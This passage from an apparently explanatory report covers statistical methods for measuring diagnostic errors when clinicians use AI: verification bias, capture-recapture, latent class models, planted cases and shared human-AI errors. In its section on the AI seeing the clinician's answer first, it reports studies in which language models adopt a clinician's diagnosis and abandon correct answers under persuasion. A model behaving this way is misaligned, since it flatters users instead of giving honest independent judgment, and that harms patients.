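Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of patients with positive and negative results, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of verified patients in each group who have the disease. The arithmetic is the same as in the weighted audit, and Shojania and colleagues used similar reasoning to correct for deaths without an autopsy. Unlike in the audit, nobody chose the verified patients at random, so the correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, verified and unverified patients are equally likely to have the disease.

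This assumption can fail because doctors often have reasons for verifying one patient and not another. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) analysed 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, of whom only 471 went on to have the definitive test for blocked arteries. Correction lowered the scan's estimated sensitivity from 97.5% to 81.9% (95% confidence interval 68% to 93%). But if, among patients with negative scans, doctors were twice as likely to order the definitive test for those who really had the disease, perhaps because they looked unwell, the published counts would give a corrected sensitivity of about 90%. It would be about 72% if doctors were half as likely to order the test for those patients, and there is no way to tell from the data which estimate is right.

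The correction is also unstable when the sample contains few missed cases. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. They estimate that a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% are verified can be no more precise than a fully verified study of 100. If an AI program helps doctors miss fewer cancers, the sample will contain fewer missed cases and the correction will be even less stable.

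AI advice also gives doctors a new reason to order a definitive test. If either the doctor's or the program's findings can lead to a biopsy, researchers need to correct for each combination of findings separately. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a way to do this by extending the Begg-Greenes method to several tests. But the method requires some verified patients in every combination. If nobody biopsies any of the patients cleared by both the doctor and the program, researchers can't estimate how many cancers both missed without further assumptions.

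A hospital might biopsy the patients whom the program flagged and follow the others for a year. If the program missed a disease that caused no symptoms within that year, the hospital would count the miss as a correct negative result. Using a better reference standard for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*.

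### Comparing what two reviewers found

Ecologists estimate the size of a wild population by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked animals appear in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the total number of errors in a set of records. Suppose one reviewer finds 60 errors and another finds 50, including 30 that the first reviewer also found. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, the records contain 100.

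**estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) ÷ errors found by both**

The two reviewers found 80 different errors between them, so about 20 remain. Chapman's formula, a common refinement for small samples, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives an estimated total of 99 errors. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses the same formula to estimate how many infections went unreported.

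The method assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is no more likely to find errors the first found than errors the first missed. If both use the same AI program, it may point them to the same errors. Suppose each reviewer still finds as many errors as before, but the number that both find rises to 45.

| | Independent reviewers | Reviewers sharing an AI |
|---|---|---|
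| Found by A | 60 | 60 |
| Found by B | 50 | 50 |
| Found by both | 30 | 45 |
| Found by at least one | 80 | 65 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 67 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 20 | 2 |
| Real number missed by both, if there are 100 errors | 20 | 35 |

The estimate falls by a third even though the doctors made just as many errors. The audit also appears nearly complete when it has got worse.

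The estimate tends towards the true total number of errors multiplied by P(A) × P(B) ÷ P(both), where P(A) and P(B) are each reviewer's chance of finding an error and P(both) is the chance that both find it. If the reviewers find the same errors more often than chance would predict, P(both) is larger than P(A) × P(B) and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if they tend to find different errors, for example because they have different specialties.

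Positive dependence can occur even if the reviewers never communicate and use no AI. Suppose 50 of 100 errors are obvious and 50 are subtle, and each reviewer finds 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. Each would find 55 errors, and they would have about 42.5 in common, giving an estimate of 71. The estimate is too low because both reviewers find most of the obvious errors and miss most of the subtle ones.

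Software engineers met this problem when they used capture-recapture to estimate how many faults remained after several people had inspected a program or design. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that inspections do not fully meet the method's assumptions, so it underestimates the remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and many medical audits have only two.

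With three or more reviewers, researchers can estimate the dependence between pairs, but they still must make an assumption about the errors nobody found. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) point out that this assumption cannot be tested, and that models that fit the observed data equally well can produce arbitrarily different totals. In the first example, suppose the odds that the second reviewer finds an error are three times as high if the first reviewer found it. The reviewers would then have missed 60 errors instead of 20, for a total of 140. The counts of 60, 50 and 30 fit this explanation as well as they fit independence. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if researchers cannot justify an assumption from the context.

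Simulations with a known true count show that these failures can be hard to notice. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used three incomplete computer logs to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken. When each log lost records independently, the 95% interval contained the true number in 95% of simulations. When the loss rate varied between sessions but was the same for all three logs, the interval contained the true number in only 19%. The figure also fell to 19% when two of the logs lost somewhat more of the actions that the third could not record, yet the intervals were barely wider than before.

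Theodoro's live test was more encouraging. The interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs when one source was a record of what the agents had changed, but in just 10 when the only sources were two activity logs. A hospital might similarly do better to compare its reviewers' findings with later outcomes than to add another reviewer who uses the same program.

Even independent reviewers can produce a wrong total if the hospital fails to match their findings. If two reviewers describe the same missed fracture differently, the hospital might record it as two errors. If this happened to five of the 30 shared errors, the overlap would fall to 25 and the estimate would rise to 120. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares this to "ghost" animals in ecology, which appear when researchers misread a genetic sample and count the same animal as a new one.

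Taking one of the two lists from a simple random sample, drawn without regard to the other list, guarantees part of the independence. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) describes this design as an "anchor stream". Suppose the hospital with 100 known errors reviews 500 cases drawn at random from all 10,000 and finds nine errors, five of which it already knew about. The estimate is 100 × 9 ÷ 5 = 180, as in the weighted audit. Random selection does not help, however, if the reviewer overlooks the same subtle errors as the original checks.

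### Judging without a reliable reference standard

Sometimes no reviewer or test is accurate enough to serve as the truth. Latent class models treat each patient's true condition as unknown and look for the accuracy figures that best explain how often different tests agree. The best-known version, which Hui and Walter introduced in 1980, compares two tests in two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the formula for the chance that both tests are positive:

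**P(both positive) = p × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)**

The first term covers animals with the disease, and the second covers false alarms in healthy animals. The share with the disease is *p*, and *Se* and *Sp* are each test's sensitivity and specificity. Similar formulas cover the other three combinations of results. Each of the two populations provides three independent proportions, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns, which are the sensitivity and specificity of each of the two tests and the value of *p* in each population. The equations can therefore be solved, but no proportions are left over to check the assumptions.

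The model assumes that the disease is more common in one population than the other, that each test is equally accurate in both, and that the tests are conditionally independent. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that tests are conditionally independent if, once you know whether the animal is infected, one test's result does not change what you expect from the other. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that this assumption often fails, because the tests work in a similar way or because both detect severe disease more easily than mild disease.

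A doctor who has seen a program's advice is not independent of it, so a statistical model that assumes independence can overestimate the accuracy of both. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the doctor and the program each identify 140 of them with no false alarms. If their misses were independent, they would identify 98 of the same patients. If the doctor usually follows the program, that number might be 126. The model would then estimate that 156 patients have the disease instead of 200, and that the doctor and the program each have a sensitivity of 90% instead of 70%. It would fit the data perfectly, but its estimate would include only about two of the 46 patients whom both missed.

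Researchers can use models that allow for dependence, but these need more tests, more populations or outside information about accuracy. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that ignoring dependence biased the results. It recommends allowing for dependence between tests among patients with the disease, even when researchers are unsure that it exists, because doing so reduced precision only slightly. Wrongly assuming independence was still much better than treating an imperfect test as always correct. In AI-assisted diagnosis, recording the doctor's opinion before the doctor sees the program's output would at least remove the dependence that the advice creates.

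### Planting cases with known answers

The most direct way to measure a detection probability is to plant known errors or diseases and count how many of them people find.

**detection probability = planted cases found ÷ planted cases**

If reviewers find 35 of 50 planted errors, their detection probability is about 70%. If they also find 63 real errors, the estimated total is 63 ÷ 0.7 = 90. This assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as real ones.

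Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, planted mammograms from 50 women with cancer and 50 without in a hospital's routine breast screening over nine months. The planted cases had invented names and records. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case as unusual. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, they missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work.

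Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how common cancer was, about 1% of cases in the clinic and 50% in the laboratory. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, a hospital that measured its radiologists' detection probability in a test session would probably overestimate it.

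The finding also complicates the use of Hui-Walter models for human judgment. These models need populations with different disease rates, but a radiologist may be less sensitive where disease is rarer. AI triage could have a similar effect within one hospital. If a program sorts scans into high-risk and low-risk piles, cancer becomes rarer in the low-risk pile, and radiologists might miss a larger share of the cancers there. This is an inference from Evans and colleagues' study, which did not involve sorting.

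Planted cases may differ from real misses in other ways. Evans and colleagues chose cancers of various types and difficulties. Radiologists had found some of them at screening, and others were visible in hindsight on an earlier mammogram that had been read as normal. Somebody had eventually found every one of these cancers, because a cancer that nobody ever finds cannot be planted.

If a hospital uses planted cases to evaluate AI, the program has to process each one as it would a real case, so that the doctor sees its actual output, including its mistakes. The cases should not come from the program's training data, or it might do unusually well on them. The hospital also has to keep planted cases out of patients' real records and prevent them from taking up time needed for urgent work.

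### Separate estimates with and without AI

Two trials of AI in colonoscopy, described in *Third Eye?*, show why researchers need separate detection probabilities for work done with AI and without it. Patients had two colonoscopies in a row, one with AI and one without, in random order. The second examination checked the first, and the recorded miss rate was the share of all adenomas found that turned up only in the second. Examinations done with AI were therefore checked without it, and vice versa. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, the check was weaker for the group examined with AI first, and a larger share of that group's misses went unrecorded.

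A rough correction is possible if the two examinations miss adenomas independently. Let *r* be the chance of finding a given adenoma without AI, and *a* the chance of finding it with AI.

**recorded miss rate without AI = (1 − r)a ÷ [r + (1 − r)a]**

**recorded miss rate with AI = (1 − a)r ÷ [a + (1 − a)r]**

In the trial by Wang and colleagues, the recorded rates were 40.0% without AI and 13.9% with it. Solving the two equations gives an *r* of 54% and an *a* of 77%. The same calculation works for the other trial, which had 280 patients.

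| | Recorded miss rate without AI | Recorded miss rate with AI | Corrected miss rate without AI | Corrected miss rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 40.0% | 13.9% | 46% | 23% |
| 280-patient trial | 32.4% | 15.5% | 38% | 23% |

AI still reduces misses substantially after correction, but in the trial by Wang and colleagues, doctors without AI missed about twice as many adenomas as those with it, rather than nearly three times as many. Applying the AI-assisted check's detection probability of 77% to both groups would give a miss rate with AI of 17%, which is too low. Even the corrected rates are probably underestimates, because some adenomas lie where doctors are unlikely to see them in either examination. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* adds that doctors may learn from the first examination or behave differently during the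 second.

Using AI for the second examination in both groups would not solve the problem. The program would tend to miss the same adenomas it had missed in the AI-first group, so it would still find a smaller share of the remaining adenomas in that group. A hospital should therefore draw one random sample of cases diagnosed with AI and another of cases diagnosed without it, have the same reviewers read both without using AI or knowing the earlier diagnoses, and weight each sample by its own selection rate. If AI makes errors rarer, the sample of AI-assisted cases needs to be larger to estimate the error rate with the same relative precision.

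Planted cases can provide a second estimate for each group, but a hospital would need about 290 planted cancers per group to distinguish reliably between detection probabilities of 70% and 80%. At the rate Evans and colleagues managed, one department would take almost nine years to plant the 580 cancers needed for both groups, so several hospitals would have to pool their results.

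## Whether clinicians and AI fail on the same cases

An AI program can catch a doctor's mistake only if it is right about a case the doctor got wrong. Suppose a doctor and a program each misdiagnose 10% of patients. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1% of patients. If they always fail on the same patients, both will be wrong about 10%, and the program will never catch a mistake. The program is equally accurate in both cases, so a hospital can't tell from accuracy alone how many of its doctors' errors the program could catch.

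### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers faced this problem before doctors did. By the 1980s, some safety-critical systems, including the flap controls of the Airbus A310, ran two separately written programs and compared their outputs. The designers assumed that separate programmers would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

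Six of the 27 programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 of the million tests. They did so in 1,255, about ten times as many. A program from the University of California, Irvine, failed only 936 of the million tests, but these included all 323 that one program from the University of Virginia failed.

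The students were told not to discuss the work, and the shared faults spanned both universities, so copying is an unlikely explanation. Some students made the same geometry mistakes. For example, more than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. In a questionnaire, the students also named much the same parts of the problem as the hardest. Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other programs, but it shows that working separately doesn't guarantee independent errors.

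### Why hard cases produce shared errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how such overlap arises without any contact between programmers. They defined the difficulty of an input as the share of programmers whose programs would fail on it. If 40% would fail on a given input, two programs picked at random both fail on it 16% of the time. Averaging over all inputs gives:

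**P(both wrong) = (average error rate)² + variance of difficulty**

If some inputs are harder than others, the variance is positive, and two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Doctors and AI programs differ more than two student programmers do, and may struggle with different cases. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. They used a more general version of the formula for the chance that the radiologist and the software both overlook a cancer:

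**P(both wrong) = human error rate × machine error rate + covariance of difficulty**

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both the clinician and the AI, and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In an invented example, a clinician diagnoses 1,000 patients and misdiagnoses 5% of the 800 easy cases and 40% of the 200 hard ones, making 120 errors in total. Three AI programs also make 120 errors each, but on different cases.

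| AI program | Its errors on the 800 easy cases | Its errors on the 200 hard cases | Both wrong | Clinician's errors it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggles with the same cases | 40 | 80 | 34 | 86 |
| Finds every case equally hard | 96 | 24 | 14 | 106 |
| Struggles only with the clinician's easy cases | 120 | 0 | 6 | 114 |

A developer can therefore make a program more accurate without making it much more useful. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical but realistic figures, equivalent to 900 easy and 100 difficult cancers. The software misses 63 of the easy cancers and 41 of the difficult ones, and radiologists using it miss 189 in total. If the software missed a tenth as many easy cancers, it would miss 57 fewer, but the radiologists would miss only about two fewer, because they usually notice an easy cancer whether or not the software marks it. With the same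 improvement on difficult cancers, the software would miss 37 fewer and the radiologists about 18 fewer.

The figure of 18 may be too high. It assumes that radiologists miss 90% of the difficult cancers that the software fails to mark and 40% of those it marks, and that the marks cause the whole difference. But the unmarked cancers may be the faintest, which radiologists would miss more often even without the software.

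### An audit of paired errors

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that each hospital measure the overlap between clinicians' and a language model's errors on its own cases before adopting the model. A clinician records a diagnosis and a plan without seeing the model's output. The hospital gives the same information to a locked version of the model, which the vendor cannot change during the audit. Reviewers score both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance and sort each case into one of four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong.

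In a worked example of 1,000 cases, the clinician alone is wrong in 8.0%, the model alone in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%.

**expected if independent = 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71%**

**observed ÷ expected = 1.5% ÷ 0.71% = 2.1**

The clinician and the model are wrong on the same case about twice as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Amoei and colleagues also recommend reporting a correlation coefficient, but here it would be only about 0.10, which a reader might dismiss as negligible.

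They suggest that a hospital set a limit beforehand. For instance, the clinician and the model should both be wrong on the same case no more than 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. In the example, that limit is 0.86%. The model fails because the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate, 0.9% to 2.5%, is entirely above the limit, though only just. If the interval included the limit, the audit would be inconclusive, and the hospital would have to score more cases or restrict where it used the model. They recommend a separate, tighter limit for cases where an error could cause serious harm.

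An audit of 1,000 cases is usually too small for a good model to pass. At the example's error rates, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of the time. They would be expected to share about seven errors, but the whole confidence interval would fall below the limit only if the audit found two or fewer. Nearly all the other audits would be inconclusive. With 20,000 cases, the pair would pass 60% of the time, but scoring that many would take about 1,700 hours at Marks and colleagues' pace of five minutes a record.

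The ratio can also mislead if a hospital uses it to choose between models. Model B in this comparison is invented.

| Per 1,000 cases | Model in the worked example | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 845 | 895 |
| Only the clinician wrong | 80 | 85 |
| Only the model wrong | 60 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 10 |
| Both wrong, if independent | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 2.1 | 5.3 |

Model B makes fewer errors and is right on more of the cases the clinician gets wrong, yet its ratio is much worse because its few errors are mostly on hard cases. The ratio measures how wrong it would be to assume that the model and the clinician err independently. A hospital needs the four counts to judge how useful a model could be.

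A poor reference standard distorts the both-wrong cell most, because that cell is so small. If the standard is wrong in ten of the 1,000 cases, and the clinician and the model are both right in eight of those, the audit would record eight shared errors that never happened. That is more than the total expected if the clinician's and the model's errors were independent. The audit can also count a shared error as a case that both got right, if the reviewers who set the standard overlook the same disease as the clinician and the model. Later outcomes or tissue results could expose some of these missed errors.

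Amoei and colleagues advise sending cases where the clinician and the model disagree to an independent second clinician. In their example, this would add 140 reviews per 1,000 cases and could correct up to 80 of the first clinician's 95 errors. If the clinician and the model gave the same wrong answer in the other 15, nobody would review those cases, and a hospital that counted errors only through disagreements would miss them.

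As of October 2026, Amoei and colleagues knew of no published four-cell breakdown comparing unaided clinicians with a locked language model on cases from a hospital that planned to use it. Most of the available measurements come from written or simulated cases and from mammograms.

### How much overlap researchers have found

The largest comparison, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), covers 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors submit and solve diagnostic puzzles. It compares 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with lists from five language models. The correct diagnosis was missing from individual physicians' lists in 49% of cases, and from the models' lists in 34% to 54%.

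Individual physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed, and models listed it in 31% to 51% of the cases a physician missed. Combining a physician's list with a model's gave better results than either alone, which Zöller and colleagues attribute to people and models making different errors.

But the same percentages show that the errors were not independent. The most accurate model and an individual physician missed the same diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with the 17% that independence predicts. For the least accurate model, the figures were about 34% and 26%. The ratios of observed to predicted shared misses were therefore 1.4 and 1.3. Errors were so common here that the ratio could not have risen much above 2 even if the physicians had missed every diagnosis that the model missed, so the gap between these ratios and the 2.1 in the audit example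 overstates the difference in overlap.

It also matters whether two wrong answers are the same, because a disagreement might prompt another look, while matching answers can be mistaken for confirmation. Zöller and colleagues found that two models agreed on their top diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did, and that the difference was especially large when both were wrong. A second language model is therefore more likely than a physician to repeat the first model's mistake. In screening, where the answer is yes or no, two readers who miss the same cancer always give the same wrong answer.

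These cases were not a random sample of medical practice. The platform's editors may have left out very difficult or rare cases and chosen few of the simple ones that doctors see every day. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also several generations old.

Newer models still share errors. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, tested five AI systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 150 simulated primary care consultations in Polish. The systems' top diagnoses were wrong in 18% to 33% of cases. All five were wrong on the same eight cases, which probably would not have happened even once if their errors had been independent. In seven of those eight, every physician who saw the case was wrong too. Physicians were wrong in 43% of cases overall, so if their errors were independent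 of the systems' errors, we would expect all the physicians to be wrong in no more than three or four of the eight.

The result comes from the company that makes one of the five systems, though it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the overlap. A more serious concern is that a diagnosis nearly everyone misses may be a questionable reference standard. In some of the seven cases, the physicians and programs might have given a reasonable answer that the case's writers had not chosen.

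The evidence from mammography is mixed. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on cancers that both radiologists had missed. Amoei and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the abnormalities radiologists find difficult are difficult for AI too. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* offers some evidence that humans and AI miss different kinds of cancer. Of 95 cancers, at least one human first reader missed 15 and the AI missed eight. Four of the 15 cancers missed by human readers appeared as an asymmetry between the breasts or an area of increased density, and seven appeared as a distinct mass. Of the eight the AI missed, none appeared as an asymmetry or increased density, and seven appeared as a distinct mass. With so few cancers, chance could explain these differences.

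Clinicians and AI sometimes fail on the same cases because they work from the same information. A program that reads only the doctor's notes has little chance of finding a disease if the doctor never asked about its main symptom. An audit that gives both the same record would count this as a shared error, even though the program might have asked the right question itself. In the study by Nkansah and colleagues, each physician and each AI system questioned the simulated patient separately, so one could find a clue the others missed. A hospital that gave a program its doctors' notes might see more overlap than that study suggests.

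### When the AI sees the clinician's answer first

The overlap can grow when clinicians and AI work together. Clinicians may defer to the AI, but a language model may also adopt the clinician's diagnosis, and then it no longer offers a second opinion. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US clinicians to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after giving their own answers. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case independently and disregard what the clinician had written.

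The researchers later examined a sample of 58 cases, half from each group. The AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI answered second and 3% when it answered first. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. Overall scores were 82% when the AI answered second and 85% when it answered first, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, clinicians scored about nine percentage points higher when the AI answered first.

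The sample was small, and the two groups contained different clinicians. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) avoided the second problem in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* by giving GPT-4o the trial's cases with and without the clinicians' written answers. GPT-4o's list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's in 8.3% of runs without those answers and 79.4% with them.

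They then tested 21 versions and settings of eight models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model answered alone, then with an expert's list that included the correct diagnosis, and then with the same list after the researchers removed the correct diagnosis and substituted misguided next steps. The expert's full list raised the share of answers containing the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because the models could copy it. The misleading version lowered that share by an average of 5.4 points, with a statistically significant drop for 14 of the 21. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell.

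This influence can make a model look more accurate while it catches fewer mistakes. Suppose the model in the audit example is given the clinician's diagnosis before it answers. It adopts the right answer in 40 of the 60 cases where only the model would have been wrong. It also abandons the right answer in about five of the 80 cases where only the model would have been right, in line with the average drop that Lopez and colleagues measured.

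| Per 1,000 cases | Model answers alone | Model sees the clinician's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 845 | 885 |
| Only the clinician wrong | 80 | 75 |
| Only the model wrong | 60 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 20 |
| Model's error rate | 7.5% | 4.0% |

The model's error rate nearly halves, but the number of cases in which both are wrong rises by a third. With a drop as large as GPT-4o's, both would be wrong in about 43 cases. The clinician makes the same 95 errors throughout, but fewer of them now produce a noticeable disagreement.

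A model that never changed its answer would avoid this problem but would be hard to correct. When Lopez and colleagues argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis after the model had chosen the right one, GPT-4o switched in 97.0% of runs, while GPT-5 with its reasoning mode on switched in only 5.6% to 7.3%. When they argued for the right diagnosis after the model had chosen a wrong one, GPT-4o always switched, but GPT-5 did so in only 26% to 28% of runs.

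Some of the influence is easy to reduce. Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was unsure, which restored the lost accuracy in all three models they tried it on and kept the benefit of good advice. A hospital could add this statement to every query, since a doctor who is confidently wrong would not think to include it. The researchers also ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This reduced the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but also discarded some helpful recommendations.

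Even when the clinician and the model each record an answer before seeing the other's, the model may not be independent of the clinician if the chart it reads already includes a working diagnosis, such as "probable kidney stone". A hospital could measure this effect by running the model twice on a sample of cases, once with the full chart and once without the clinician's working diagnosis, and comparing how many of the clinician's errors it catches each time.

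## Errors that advice corrects and errors it causes

An audit of doctors' unaided judgments shows how many errors an AI program could correct, but doctors may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Advice corrects an error when a doctor who would have got the case wrong alone gets it right, and induces an error when a doctor who would have got it right alone gets it wrong. Many trials report only average accuracy with and without AI, which can stay the same even when the advice corrects many errors and induces just as many.

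### Why an average hides both kinds of change

With AI, a doctor's correct answers are the cases the doctor would get right either way plus the corrected errors. Without AI, they are the cases the doctor would get right either way plus the cases that advice would have spoiled. Subtracting one total from the other removes the cases that are right either way:

**change in accuracy = share of corrected errors − share of induced errors**

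*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) derived this identity for breast screening, and it applies equally to language models. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer with passages from its sources and could change their own.

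| 736 decisions | Right after advice | Wrong after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right before advice | 498 | 23 (induced errors) |
| Wrong before advice | 110 (corrected errors) | 105 |

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 14.9% of decisions and changed 3.1% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 11.8 percentage points. The two accuracy figures alone would be consistent with anything from 87 corrected errors and no induced ones to 215 corrected and 128 induced.

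A result of no change is just as ambiguous. A doctor who diagnoses 80% of cases correctly both with and without AI might have ignored its advice, or might have corrected every original error and made as many new ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. This average result can't show whether the physicians disregarded GPT-4 or its good and bad effects cancelled out.

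### Which designs separate the two

To count corrected and induced errors, researchers need the same doctor's judgment of the same case with and without advice.

| Design | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Different doctors, or different cases, with and without AI | Only the net change | Cannot count corrected or induced errors |
| The same doctor reads each case twice, weeks apart | Both kinds of change | Doctors may remember cases, and their readings vary by chance |
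| The same doctor answers before and after seeing the advice | Both kinds of change | A second look may change the answer even without advice |

The MASAI trial of breast screening belongs in the first row, because each woman had either AI-supported or standard screening. Chanda and colleagues' experiment belongs in the last row. They acknowledge that it can't separate the effect of the advice from that of thinking again. Answering before seeing the advice may also make doctors more attached to their own opinion than they would be in a clinic where the AI's output is already on the screen.

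Chance is a bigger problem when the two readings are weeks apart, because a doctor may read the same case differently the second time. Suppose a radiologist has a 70% chance of spotting a particular cancer on each reading, and AI makes no difference. In 21% of pairs of readings, the radiologist would miss the cancer without AI and find it with AI. In another 21%, the opposite would happen. The first group would look like corrected errors and the second like induced errors. The two groups cancel out on average, so the estimate of the net change is unbiased, but the counts of corrected and induced errors are both too high.

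In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) analysed a trial in which readers changed about 28% of their decisions between a reading with software and one without it. They could not rule out chance as the explanation. Researchers can measure how much doctors' decisions vary by chance by asking them to read some cases twice without AI. If doctors change 60 correct answers per 1,000 to wrong ones between two unaided readings, and 80 when the second reading includes AI, the advice has added a net 20 or so such errors per 1,000. It may have caused more than 20 while preventing some that would have happened without it.

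Some slips occur even when a physician gives the two answers minutes apart. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 23 cases, and the model was wrong in 17 of them. The published counts imply that in the other six, the model's answer matched the correct one the physician abandoned.

A larger trial reported far fewer induced errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists each read 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart and in random order. Of 5,264 pairs of readings, 477 went from wrong to right with AI and 32 went from right to wrong, a net gain of 8.5 percentage points. Only 12 of the 32 new errors involved adopting a wrong diagnosis from the AI. The benefit was similar when counting only each pathologist's first reading of a case, so memory of the cases probably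 does not explain the gain.

The low count partly reflects how rarely this AI was wrong. It displayed a wrong diagnosis in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so the AI's error did not replace a correct diagnosis. The pathologist had been right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings, and switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis in 12 of those. The pathologists were therefore not especially resistant to bad advice, but they received little of it on cases they could diagnose alone.

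In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. In about 7% of cases, the experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after inaccurate advice. An earlier review had found rates of 6% to 11% across several medical fields. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts did not repeat the task without AI, so some of the switches may reflect ordinary variation in their estimates.

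### When no average effect concealed help and harm

Povyakalo and colleagues re-examined the same trial that Alberdi and colleagues analysed. It tested R2 ImageChecker, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Fifty readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) each read 180 mammograms with and without the software. Sixty mammograms showed cancer, including 20 cancers that screening had originally missed. The trial's own researchers found that the software made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity, and they found no evidence that it affected more and less able readers differently.

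Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that the average hid opposite effects. They measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software. Eighteen of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero because all 50 readers found them. They measured each reader's ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, again without the software. A reader who recalled women at random would score 0 and a perfect reader would score 1. The readers' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

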